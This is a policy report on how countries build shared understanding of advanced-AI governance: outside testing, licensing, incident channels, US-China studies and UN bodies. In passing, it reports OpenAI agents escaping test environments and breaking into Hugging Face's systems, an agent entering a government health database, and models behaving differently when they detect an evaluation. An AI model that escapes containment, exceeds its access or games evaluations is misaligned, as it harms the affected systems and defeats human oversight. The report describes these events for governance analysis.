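# Building shared understanding of governance mechanisms for advanced AI across countries

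## What a governance mechanism is, and what sharing an understanding of one involves

Governance mechanisms for advanced artificial intelligence are arrangements that governments can use to manage its dangers, such as licences for developers, compulsory accident reports, tests before a model goes on sale, or an international inspectorate. Governments share an understanding of a mechanism when they describe it, its requirements and its likely effects in compatible terms, whether or not they want it. For example, two governments can interpret a proposed licensing rule the same way and still vote on opposite sides.

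The subject is international because companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest general-purpose models, while the risks are global (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* covers twenty jurisdictions that host no leading developer, including Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the European Union. A government in that position depends partly on rules that others write, and it needs to know what those rules require.

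### Advanced AI and its governance mechanisms

Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and those expected to follow. General-purpose systems "can perform a wide variety of tasks", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, describes frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so the standard rises as the technology improves. Some laws instead use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model falls under special rules. The EU presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, while a California statute sets its threshold at 10²⁶. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report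 led from China with a co-lead at Cambridge, sets no compute threshold and includes robots and groups of AI agents built on frontier models.

A governance mechanism is a specific arrangement for steering AI development or use. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* describes governance systems as made up of "norms, policies, laws, processes, and institutions". A mechanism is one identifiable part that a government could adopt or refuse. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), a study of supranational AI governance texts, gives typical examples, including testing and risk management within an organisation, and certification, standards and incident reporting across a sector. The study also counts legal rights, such as workers' rights, as mechanisms, though these seem better described as what the mechanisms protect.

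People who discuss mechanisms often confuse functions, instruments and institutions. A function is a job that needs doing, such as detecting dangerous capabilities in a new model. An instrument is a means of doing that job, such as a law that requires testing. An institution is the body that applies the instrument, such as an inspectorate. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) list eight functions, from supporting safety research to monitoring compliance, and stress that governments could divide them among organisations in several ways. In *Foundations for the Future*, Stix (2021) treats regulation and standards as instruments and argues that they need new institutions to apply them. One classification of instruments that Natorski (2025) reviews in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* ranges from ethical codes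 and industry self-governance through contracts, licences and standards to international agreements and national laws with effects abroad.

Britain shows why the distinction matters. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, so the function and the institution both exist. But the institute has no statutory mandate, and companies choose which models to submit. A foreign official who hears that Britain has an AI testing institute could easily infer that British law requires testing. The same confusion could arise elsewhere, because 23 of the 136 provisions on evaluation and verification that Schwab and colleagues collected set up institutes, toolkits and the like without requiring any tests.

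### Five steps from talk to action

It helps to divide the path from a first conversation to a working international rule into five steps.

1. **Common terms.** Governments use words such as "model" and "independent" for the same things, or at least know how their uses differ.
2. **A common description of the options.** For each version of a mechanism, they can state who must do what, when, and what happens if they fail to.
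3. **A common estimate of effects.** They hold a similar view of what each option would achieve and cost, including how uncertain that view is.
4. **A common preference.** They want the same option.
5. **A binding commitment.** They accept an obligation to carry it out.

Shared understanding covers the first three. The fourth depends on interests and values, which better evidence may inform but will not settle. The fifth also depends on domestic law and politics.

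Governments do not always take the steps in order. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, a smaller group than the one that agreed to the Declaration held a session on testing. The chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), supports testing frontier models before and after deployment. It leaves shared methods for later work and shared standards for "due course". The participants were therefore close to a common preference for testing before they had a common description of a test.

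### Outside testing before release, step by step

Outside testing means someone other than the developer examines a model before release. The EU's version rests on the AI Act and on the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. Georgetown University's CSET described that chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models. The United States' version comes from Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

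"Outside testing of a model before release" can mean different things under the European Code and the American order. Under the Code, an "independent external" party has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free of the developer's control. Under the order, the outsider is the federal government. In the Code, "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including advanced versions with few or no safeguards. The order applies to a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify by measuring their cyber capabilities. A very large model with weak hacking skills could therefore fall under the European rules but not the American ones. The American window of up to 30 days ends when the developer plans to give the model to selected "trusted partners",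 so "before release" may mean well before the public can use it.

Once officials agree on terms, they still have to describe what each scheme requires. The word "voluntary" can confuse them because both sides use it, but for different things. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary in that developers may choose another way to show that they comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The underlying duty is legally binding, since Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to carry out adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail. The American order makes participation itself voluntary and says that its section on frontier models must not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

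*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, says the administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August 2026 and declined to publish it. The article calls the scheme voluntary "in name only". Another government cannot determine whether the scheme is voluntary in practice by reading the public order.

The European scheme is public but still hard to describe, and a negotiator who had read only one of the following two accounts would describe it wrongly. Schwab and colleagues conclude that it does not require a third party to take part in testing. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki, reports that an appendix to the Code does require signatories to bring in independent external evaluators, unless the model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply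 or the company cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. Distinguishing the Act, which binds every developer of such models, from the Code, which binds only its signatories, makes the two accounts easier to reconcile.

**Effects.** A test's effects include whether it would catch a dangerous model and what burdens it would impose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma": capabilities grow quickly while evidence about risks arrives slowly, so governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. One weakness of testing is that some models can tell an evaluation from real use and behave differently, according to the report's press release, which AAP carried as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The European Code tries to address the general gap between test results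 and real-world behaviour by requiring "external validity", meaning that results should be a usable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. It suggests that developers document the test environment and how it differs from the real world.

A second government could examine such documentation and form its own estimate. This would be harder with the American benchmark, which is classified; the order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers but does not mention other governments. The World Internet Conference report calls for coordinated evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence", a standard that would be hard to meet with secret results. A more basic obstacle is that most of the testing provisions that Schwab and colleagues examined name a type of test but omit the threshold, the benchmark and the condition for failure. Without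 a definition of failure, nobody can estimate how often a test would stop a release.

Some disagreements come from different **preferences**, and explaining the mechanism further won't resolve them. Suppose two governments accept the estimate that a month of outside testing would reveal most serious hacking capabilities and delay each release by that month. A country whose companies are racing foreign rivals may consider the delay a heavy loss, while a country that imports its models may consider it minor.

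The history of the American order shows the same dispute inside one government. According to an article in Just Security, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested in spring 2026 that models be vetted before release "just like an FDA drug". President Trump then pulled a draft of the order hours before he was due to sign it. The loudest public objection, according to Lawfare, was that the draft would slow American developers in the race with China, and the version he signed cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30. The Just Security article describes the government benchmark as a sturdy foundation but criticizes the administration for refusing to make the review binding. People on both sides could agree on every detail of how the review works and still disagree about how strict it should be.

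Few governments have taken the last step, commitment, even at home. Of the 136 provisions in the survey of twenty jurisdictions, six sit in binding law, and two of those, Article 55 in the EU and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act, place a testing duty on the model's developer. At the international level, the Bletchley testing statement describes what governments "plan to" do. A treaty would go further, but it would open new disputes about verification, meaning who checks that states and companies keep their promises, and it would have to specify what happens after a bad result. Eleven of the surveyed jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. If the other ten promised to test models and changed nothing else, their evaluators could discover a dangerous model and have no authority to block its release.

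### Harmonisation, interoperability and mutual recognition

Countries that reach common ground can connect their rules in more than one way. One way is harmonisation, which makes the rules the same. For example, the EU's definitions of general-purpose AI apply directly in its member countries, so a developer faces the same definitions in France and Germany.

Interoperability lets different rules work together. A developer might test a model once and record the conditions in enough detail for officials in Brussels and Seoul to judge the result against their own laws. The laws would stay different, but the developer would not have to run the whole test twice.

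Under mutual recognition, one country accepts test results or certificates issued under another's rules. For example, South Korea would accept a European certificate without requiring a further test. The Bletchley testing statement comes close to this. Governments there planned to share test results, when they could do so safely, with countries where a model would be deployed, but a government that receives a result can still demand its own test.

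These arrangements require different amounts of common ground. Interoperability can work with the first two steps alone, since each side keeps the rule it prefers. Mutual recognition also requires the third, because a government has to believe that the foreign test would catch what its own would. Harmonisation normally requires a common preference, so it is the most demanding goal for countries that disagree about regulation.

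### From Bletchley to the UN resolution

- **1–2 November 2023.** The UK hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The 28 countries represented, including the United States and China, and the EU resolve to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI risks, while their declaration recognises that "our approaches may differ". The summit also gives rise to the International AI Safety Report, whose writers, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), trace their mandate to the governments that attended.
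- **2 November 2023.** Ten of those countries and the EU, meeting with AI companies, plan joint work on safety testing. China is not on the list of participants. The UK launches its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute.
- **21 March 2024.** The UN General Assembly adopts a resolution on AI for sustainable development.
- **May 2024 and February 2025.** South Korea and France host the follow-up summits, to continue the international collaboration Out-Law had singled out as key to Bletchley's significance.
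- **September 2024.** The Council of Europe opens its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius. It is the only binding international treaty on AI, and it covers AI systems in general.
- **22 September 2024.** UN member states adopt the Global Digital Compact and with it the decision to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance.
- **26 August 2025.** The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of the two bodies sets them up, for non-military matters only. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) has 40 members and the task of assessing evidence each year without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the UN Dialogue) is a yearly meeting for governments and others to discuss cooperation, including the "interoperability and compatibility" of their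 approaches. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, due in New York in 2027, must consult governments in order to agree on "common understandings" of priority areas, a phrase that the resolution does not define.

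## How far countries agree on AI risks and on what to do about them

Governments agree more about the dangers of advanced AI than about the rules and institutions that should deal with them, but the difference is smaller than it first appears. Part of their agreement on risks is only verbal, because two governments can name the same danger and have different events in mind. The US and Chinese governments also both already support one mechanism, telling other countries about serious AI accidents.

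### The Bletchley Declaration and the scientists' statements

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote its warning of "substantial risks" from deliberate misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The declaration is much vaguer about remedies. It mentions openness from developers, ways of measuring models and tools for testing them, but it is not binding and leaves each country to write its own policies.

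All 28 countries endorsed a description of the risks, but fewer than half of them, not including China, joined the next day's plan for testing. This doesn't prove that the others were unwilling, since the list of participants may reflect whom the host chose to invite as much as which countries were willing to join.

Governments struggled to repeat even their common description of the risks. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that China did not join the governments' statement at the Seoul summit in May 2024, although the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the companies' pledges there.

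Scientists have gone much further than governments in agreeing on AI risks. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are unofficial meetings of Chinese and Western researchers. Signatories of their statements include Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. In 2024 the group warned that unsafe AI may pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" through misuse and loss of control.

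The group's mechanisms are also more specific than anything in the Bletchley text. In 2023 it recommended "red lines" that no AI system may cross. Operators would have to immediately shut down every copy of a system that crossed one. Developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators, during training and before deployment, that their systems would stay within the lines. The group also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. Its later Beijing statement gave examples of red lines, such as an AI system copying itself without permission or deceiving regulators.

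The IDAIS statements suggest that researchers from rival countries can agree on a detailed position. But the statements are weak evidence of what governments would accept, because the signatories did not have to fund their proposals or defend them to a legislature, and no government has to follow them.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

The UN Security Council had debated AI several times before (Center on International Cooperation at New York University, *Aware but Unwired*), but its meeting of 23 September 2026 was the first to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. The ambassadors had recent incidents to discuss. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped from their test environments and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company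 that hosts open-source AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

Four outside experts briefed the Council, and the risks they named partly overlapped. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN Panel, named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, named misuse, including the development of biological weapons, and loss of control. Sam Altman of OpenAI also stressed human control. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face saw the greatest danger in the "asymmetry of powerful AI", meaning that a few companies and countries hold capabilities that everyone else lacks. He also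 cautioned against fear-based accounts of AI.

Their proposals, summarized in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), varied more. Amodei wanted narrow bans that every country could support, a system for verifying commitments, and common tests. Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and secure channels for governments and infrastructure operators to share newly found weaknesses. Delangue suggested compulsory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI, according to Stanciuc. All four wanted better reporting or disclosure of AI incidents.

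The Council's five permanent members divided over who should make the rules:

- **France**, which convened the meeting, urged countries to write rules together within the UN and to set up a global governance mechanism.
- **The United Kingdom** wanted a single set of global standards and planned to pursue it when it leads the G20 in 2027, according to Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk*.
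- **China** wanted the UN to be the main channel and developing countries to have a larger say. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, also defended each country's right to choose its own AI technology, as a Chinese-language dispatch, Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), records.
- **Russia** gave priority to human control over AI but argued that each state should decide on the controls itself. Its position appears in a report by two Xinhua journalists, 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*.
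- **The United States** opposed any new global governance structure. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Kratsios also argued that worries about control are "not a reason to pause its further development". He rejected a pause but did not call the worries baseless. The American position had been consistent for months. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that in June the State Department's Jacob Helberg described the White House as "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". Helberg left room for coordination with allies against certain national security threats.

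The meeting was a briefing, so attending it placed no obligation on any state. It is still useful evidence of the gap between agreement on risks and agreement on mechanisms, because all five governments were responding to the same presentations. They came away with at least three incompatible views on who should decide: the UN, leading economies negotiating common standards, or each state alone.

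### Mechanisms that rivals have accepted

Some mechanisms have support from both the United States and China. Within days of the Council meeting, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts still valued the working groups as a way to stop problems from escalating.

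The US and Chinese governments announced the deal in nearly identical sentences, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints. The main difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither sentence explains what counts as an incident, although Bengio had asked the Council for a common definition only days before. If an American company's AI agent entered a Chinese database, took nothing and left, one side might call it an incident and the other an ordinary software fault.

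In an earlier, more precise deal, the two countries agreed to keep AI from controlling decisions about nuclear weapons. Siddiqui and colleagues cite this agreement as a sign that bilateral progress is possible. It rules out one use of AI, much like the narrow ban on AI-designed biological weapons that Amodei proposed.

Incident sharing came up again in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's November 2026 article *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* describes commitments to shared alerts about serious incidents and to outside testing "where appropriate". The signatories set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and the phrase "where appropriate" lets a company decide against testing.

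The United States and China did not sign the text, and neither did Google or Meta. Three large American companies accepted it although their own government did not. A country's companies and its government can hold different positions, which complicates any statement about the "American" position on a mechanism.

These texts tend to be less precise when more governments are involved. The IDAIS scientists, a group that included no governments, specified shutdown rules and a spending floor. Two governments agreed on a channel and a single nuclear prohibition. Six promised testing with a loophole, and the 28 at Bletchley promised little beyond further study and cooperation. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the view that countries agree less as remedies become more specific.

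### Two studies of American and Chinese documents

Diplomats write declarations for foreign readers, so what people in each country write and say at home is a better test of agreement. Two studies have compared these domestic discussions in the United States and China.

Wasil and Durgin collected public statements from officials, senior academics and company experts. For China, they first searched for the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with broadly human-level abilities, and used the results to find further search terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They ran a similar search for the United States, focusing on policymakers and testimony to Congress.

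Researchers found people in both China and the United States who worried about AI that escapes human control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. For example, a Chinese security standard requires providers to be cautious with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. The same standard deals at length with content that "violates core socialist values", a concern with no American counterpart in the documents the researchers collected. The two sides also had different ideas about cooperation. The Chinese government supported talks within the UN on an international AI institution, while a bill in the US Senate proposed a coalition of like-minded countries.

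Wasil and Durgin included only statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and they did not set out to describe the debate over whether those risks are plausible. Their collection therefore shows that the concern exists in both countries, but not how common it is. They attribute fears of human extinction in China to an influential minority of scholars.

Siddiqui and colleagues worked more systematically. In April 2024 they gathered 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the reports companies publish with new models. They left out international declarations to capture what each side tells its own public. Bilingual researchers read the documents line by line and sorted 430 passages by risk and governance approach. Two authors then graded the overlap in each category. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed,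 "moderate" meant partial agreement with important differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Governance approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing stakeholders together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | New rules and institutions; technical measures such as watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing; external auditing; licensing or registration |
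| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilots and testbeds |

Seven of the eight risks reached at least moderate overlap, compared with eight of the thirteen governance approaches. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that there is less common ground on governance, and the count supports them. But the margin is modest and depends on how finely the categories divide the subject. Merging a few of the governance categories that fell short of moderate overlap would narrow it.

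The two risks with strong overlap in the table concern ordinary qualities of a product, namely whether users know what they are dealing with and whether the system works. Dangerous capabilities, including help with weapons and escape from human control, reached only moderate overlap. These results also count against a popular version of the premise, in which rivals agree most about catastrophe.

"Moderate" agreement on mechanisms includes some large differences, for example on external auditing. American companies promised the White House that they would accept independent evaluation, partly because outsiders may find problems that a developer misses. A white paper from the Chinese company Alibaba describes a neutral third party as an option for providers that lack the staff to test for themselves. Only the American commitment presents independence as valuable in itself.

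Registration rules differ in a similar way. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained on biological sequences. Chinese rules require providers of services that could mobilise the public to file their algorithms and a security assessment with the internet regulator. Because the American rule depended on computing power and the Chinese rules depend on possible influence on society, a small model behind a popular news feed might need registration only in China, and a huge model that the public cannot use might need it only in the United States.

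There are reasons to discount these findings somewhat. The American sample relies heavily on Biden's executive order, which President Trump has since rescinded, and 161 of its 189 passages come from executive-branch documents. Companies wrote 13 of the 30 Chinese documents but only 3 of the 14 American ones, so some comparisons are between a Chinese company and the White House. The team also resolved differences in grading by discussion and did not calculate how often the graders agreed. The study is best read as a careful description of the situation in early 2024, and the American position has changed since then.

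### Governments that put other harms first

The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that neither governments nor companies agree on the dangers, on which safeguards are needed or on who should write them.

There is good support for this outside the countries that build frontier models. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier. But the UN's summary listed control, accountability and equitable access as the main themes. The number of mentions is weak evidence of shared fears, because it doesn't separate speeches about access from speeches about loss of control.

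Access to the technology is the first concern for many governments. India and many countries in the Global South judge AI governance by who can use frontier models and on what terms, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). China has raised the same concern. Fu told the Security Council that AI must not become a game for rich countries and rich people, and that exclusive "small circles" in technology harm smaller states. For governments most concerned about access, a licensing scheme that keeps powerful models in a few hands could worsen the risk they consider most important.

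The co-chairs of the first UN Dialogue identified child protection as a recurring theme. At that meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a pledge under which companies would have to prove that any system open to children is safe. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the G7 leaders made similar commitments in 2026, including safety by design, chatbots that adapt to a user's age and joint measures against AI-generated images of child abuse. They also wanted to move from isolated national rules towards a common framework. Agreement on the harm to children and agreement on mechanisms to address it seem to be advancing together, at least among wealthy democracies.

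The Center's claim is most convincing as a claim about priorities. A minister who talks mainly about access may well accept that AI could help a terrorist make a pathogen, but think access matters more this year. A small ministry still assigns its few AI specialists according to its priorities, and a government that ranks a risk last is unlikely to pay for a mechanism to reduce it.

The GCSP piece takes the opposite view and sees countries converging on both the risks and the responses. It lists four dangers that "nobody disputes": cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. This overstates the agreement. Siddiqui and colleagues found little recognition of AI persuasion as a dangerous capability in Chinese documents, although Chinese regulators have long worried about algorithms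 that can sway public opinion. The piece itself describes loss of control as the most debated of the four. Agreement is therefore firmest on cyberattacks and weapons.

On mechanisms, the same piece finds a rough consensus on special scrutiny for models trained with more than about 10²⁶ operations, testing before release, and rapid incident reports. It proposes a standard reporting window of about 72 hours, as in New York's RAISE Act. Its examples differ in legal force. They include statutes in South Korea and California, a discussion draft in the US Congress, a framework from the Emirati company G42, and testing practices at a Shanghai laboratory. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times lower than the proposed reference point. Similar ideas are clearly spreading, but mostly because individual bodies have adopted them separately, and none of these examples creates an obligation between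 governments.

### Whether the agreement on risks goes deep

Agreement on a risk is deep if governments have the same event in mind and would recognise it if it happened. Chemical weapons are a useful test because officials in both the United States and China mention them. In 2024 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-linked institute, included hazardous chemicals in a safety benchmark under "content security", the same category as gambling and pornography. Under Biden's order, by contrast, the question was how much an AI system would help someone build a weapon beyond what they could already find on the internet.

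Those are different dangers. A model that recites the properties of a toxic gas from a textbook might fail a test for forbidden content, yet give an attacker nothing new. Another model might pass the test by avoiding every banned word, but be far more dangerous because it helps a chemist fix a failed synthesis. The institute later renamed its category to refer to "red lines", which may mean that the two views are moving closer. However, a Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one version of a 2024 safety standard and removed the reference from a later draft.

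Another sign of how deep agreement goes is whether it lasts. The United States signed the Bletchley Declaration under President Biden, but a change of government was enough to alter how it talked about AI. In early 2025 Vice President JD Vance declared that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". A year later Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, complained that too many international forums, including the UN Dialogue, "maintain a general atmosphere of fear".

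Concern about misuse survived that change better than concern about loss of control. Trump's executive order of June 2026 deals with models with strong hacking skills. In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Siddiqui and colleagues had already suggested this as a topic for talks, since sources in both countries stressed the need to prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Both governments have reason to fear a well-equipped terrorist group, whatever they think of each other.

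Much of the evidence for agreement also comes from a small group of people. Bengio signed the IDAIS statements, briefed the Security Council, and testified to the US Senate. Wasil and Durgin count a passage of that testimony as American discourse. Zhang is an IDAIS signatory and also appears in the Chinese half of their collection. Several documents repeating the same scientists' views are not independent proof that governments share those views. Siddiqui and colleagues found more modest agreement in regulations and standards, but it is better evidence because officials wrote many of those texts for domestic use.

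The incidents of 2026 could strengthen the agreement. When Bengio told ambassadors that AI agents had acted against their instructions, he could cite a named company, a victim and a record of the agents' actions. Governments that disagree about how likely a loss of control over AI is can at least examine the same event and ask which mechanism would have prevented it.

### Where agreement stops

Governments share a view of some AI risks but disagree on which mechanisms to use to address them. For other risks, they do not yet agree on the risk itself.

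| Risk | Agreement that it matters | Mechanism with most support | Where agreement stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Broad, though stronger in American documents than Chinese ones | Testing for dangerous capabilities | What to test: forbidden content or real help to an attacker |
| Cyberattacks using AI | Broad | Testing before release; incident alerts | Whether testing is compulsory and who does it |
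| Loss of human control | Many governments name it, but they disagree about its urgency | A channel for reporting incidents | The definition of an incident; licensing; any global body |
| Mass persuasion | Partial | None in common | The risk itself |
| Harm to children | Broad among G7 members and at the UN | Safety by design; systems suited to a user's age | Proof of safety before children may use a system |
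| Unequal access | A priority for China and many developing countries | Open-source models; a larger voice at the UN | Whether access should come through UN rules or from American suppliers |
| Loss of privacy | Weak between the United States and China | None in common | The risk itself |

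## Why agreement on mechanisms lags behind agreement on risks

A government can sign a statement about AI risks without committing to much, but a mechanism requires someone to pay, accept limits or give up power. Four other factors slow agreement on mechanisms: some mechanisms require access to secrets, there is little evidence about which ones work, many states lack the expertise to judge them, and leading states have not settled their own rules.

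### Costs and power

The burden of governing advanced AI would fall mainly on the United States and China. According to Brookings' summary of the UN Panel's first report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. An international cap on large training runs would restrict companies in those two countries but place little direct burden on the other 191 UN members. The London think tank Chatham House concludes that the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty, because it can regulate the industry at home if it chooses.

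France and Germany endorsed the Bletchley Declaration's warning about frontier models. They also successfully lobbied to weaken the EU AI Act's requirements for foundation models, the large models that other products are built on, because they feared the requirements would hurt competitiveness. These positions are compatible because a government can believe a risk is real and still want its own companies to avoid the expense of reducing it.

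Many countries without frontier companies depend on the United States or China for technology, and Chatham House argues that anxiety about losing access has made them less eager for strict rules. The consultations before the first UN Dialogue drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

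Mechanisms also give power to whoever runs them. A body that grants licences can refuse them, so a state that expects to have little influence over the body has a reason to oppose it, even if it would welcome licensing in principle. The permanent members of the Security Council divided over this question of who decides. A risk statement gives nobody any authority, though a warning today can justify a restriction later. That drawback is small and distant, but it may be why Kratsios objected to an atmosphere of fear at international forums.

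The United States has some reason to want narrow agreements with Beijing, such as the incident channel of September 2026, so Chatham House goes too far in saying that it has no incentive at all. American law does not control what Chinese companies build and publish. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the White House framework for frontier models does not cover open models, and quotes a consultant who said it was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. If Washington fears the hacking capabilities of those models, domestic regulation will not be enough.

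### Access to secrets

Countries can sign a declaration about risk without revealing anything about anybody's models. An incident report reveals a little, such as what an AI agent did and whose system it entered. Outside testers need access to the model itself, and checking a promise about how a company trains its models could require access to the weights or the training process.

According to Chatham House, China cannot accept that last kind of access if it lets third parties see confidential weights and training processes. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer, so a dishonest inspector could give the model to a rival. Chatham House considers enforceable agreements politically untenable at present, because the United States does not want to be bound by them and China does not want inspections.

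The Chinese objection is weaker for open models, whose weights anyone can download. An inspector who examined the weights of a published version of Qwen would learn only what a competitor could already learn from them. The objection still applies to unreleased models and training methods, which an inspector would most need to see if a treaty limited the development of new systems.

The United States has secrets too, including its classified benchmark. In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) lists unanswered questions, including whether the American framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

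Companies have their own reasons for secrecy. They treat training data, model designs and safety test results as proprietary, and they avoid disclosing weaknesses that an attacker could use. Participants in the Brookings discussion suggested separating what companies should publish from what they should show only to institutions and evaluators. This would help with commercial secrets within one country, but less between rival countries, because one government may suspect an evaluator trusted by another of spying.

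### Little evidence about what works

A single incident can establish that a risk is real. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, investigators could count the agents' actions. The success of a mechanism is much harder to observe, because it consists of incidents that don't happen. If a country introduces licensing and has no serious accident for three years, the licences may have worked, the models may have been harmless, or the country may have been lucky.

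According to Chatham House, private companies control most technical evaluations, and only a handful of government institutes can verify them independently. The International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel's report both found gaps in how people measure risks and safeguards before release. Participants in the Brookings discussion wanted more data on how models behave in real use but acknowledged that it would be hard to collect.

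With so little evidence, two careful and honest governments can hold very different views of the same mechanism. One may think that compulsory testing would probably catch a dangerous model, while the other expects developers to learn how to pass the tests. Weak evidence also makes it easier for a government to choose the estimate that suits its industry, and other governments will struggle to prove it wrong.

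### Too few experts to judge

Some of the best-funded regulators have small budgets compared with those of the companies they oversee. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, and Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute in 2023. Chatham House compares these sums with industry estimates of $527 billion in capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026. Regulators mostly lack the computers and specialists to examine frontier models themselves, so they rely on developers' own reports or on voluntary access.

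The shortage affects diplomacy as well as enforcement. A ministry with no AI specialists can endorse a warning because it trusts the scientists who wrote it. To judge a licensing proposal, it has to work out whether the threshold catches any local company, who would do the testing, and whether developers might stop offering their models in the country. A ministry that cannot answer these questions has good reason to delay. Calls at the UN for capacity-building fit this explanation, but they may also reflect a wish for investment.

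Lack of expertise matters more for the many states whose support a UN agreement would need than for the United States, China and Britain. Those three countries have many of the world's AI specialists, so lack of expertise cannot explain the disagreements between them.

### Unsettled rules at home

It is hard to negotiate about a mechanism when a country keeps changing its own version of it, as the United States has done. On his first day in office, President Trump set out to free AI from government constraints. Fifteen months later, the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

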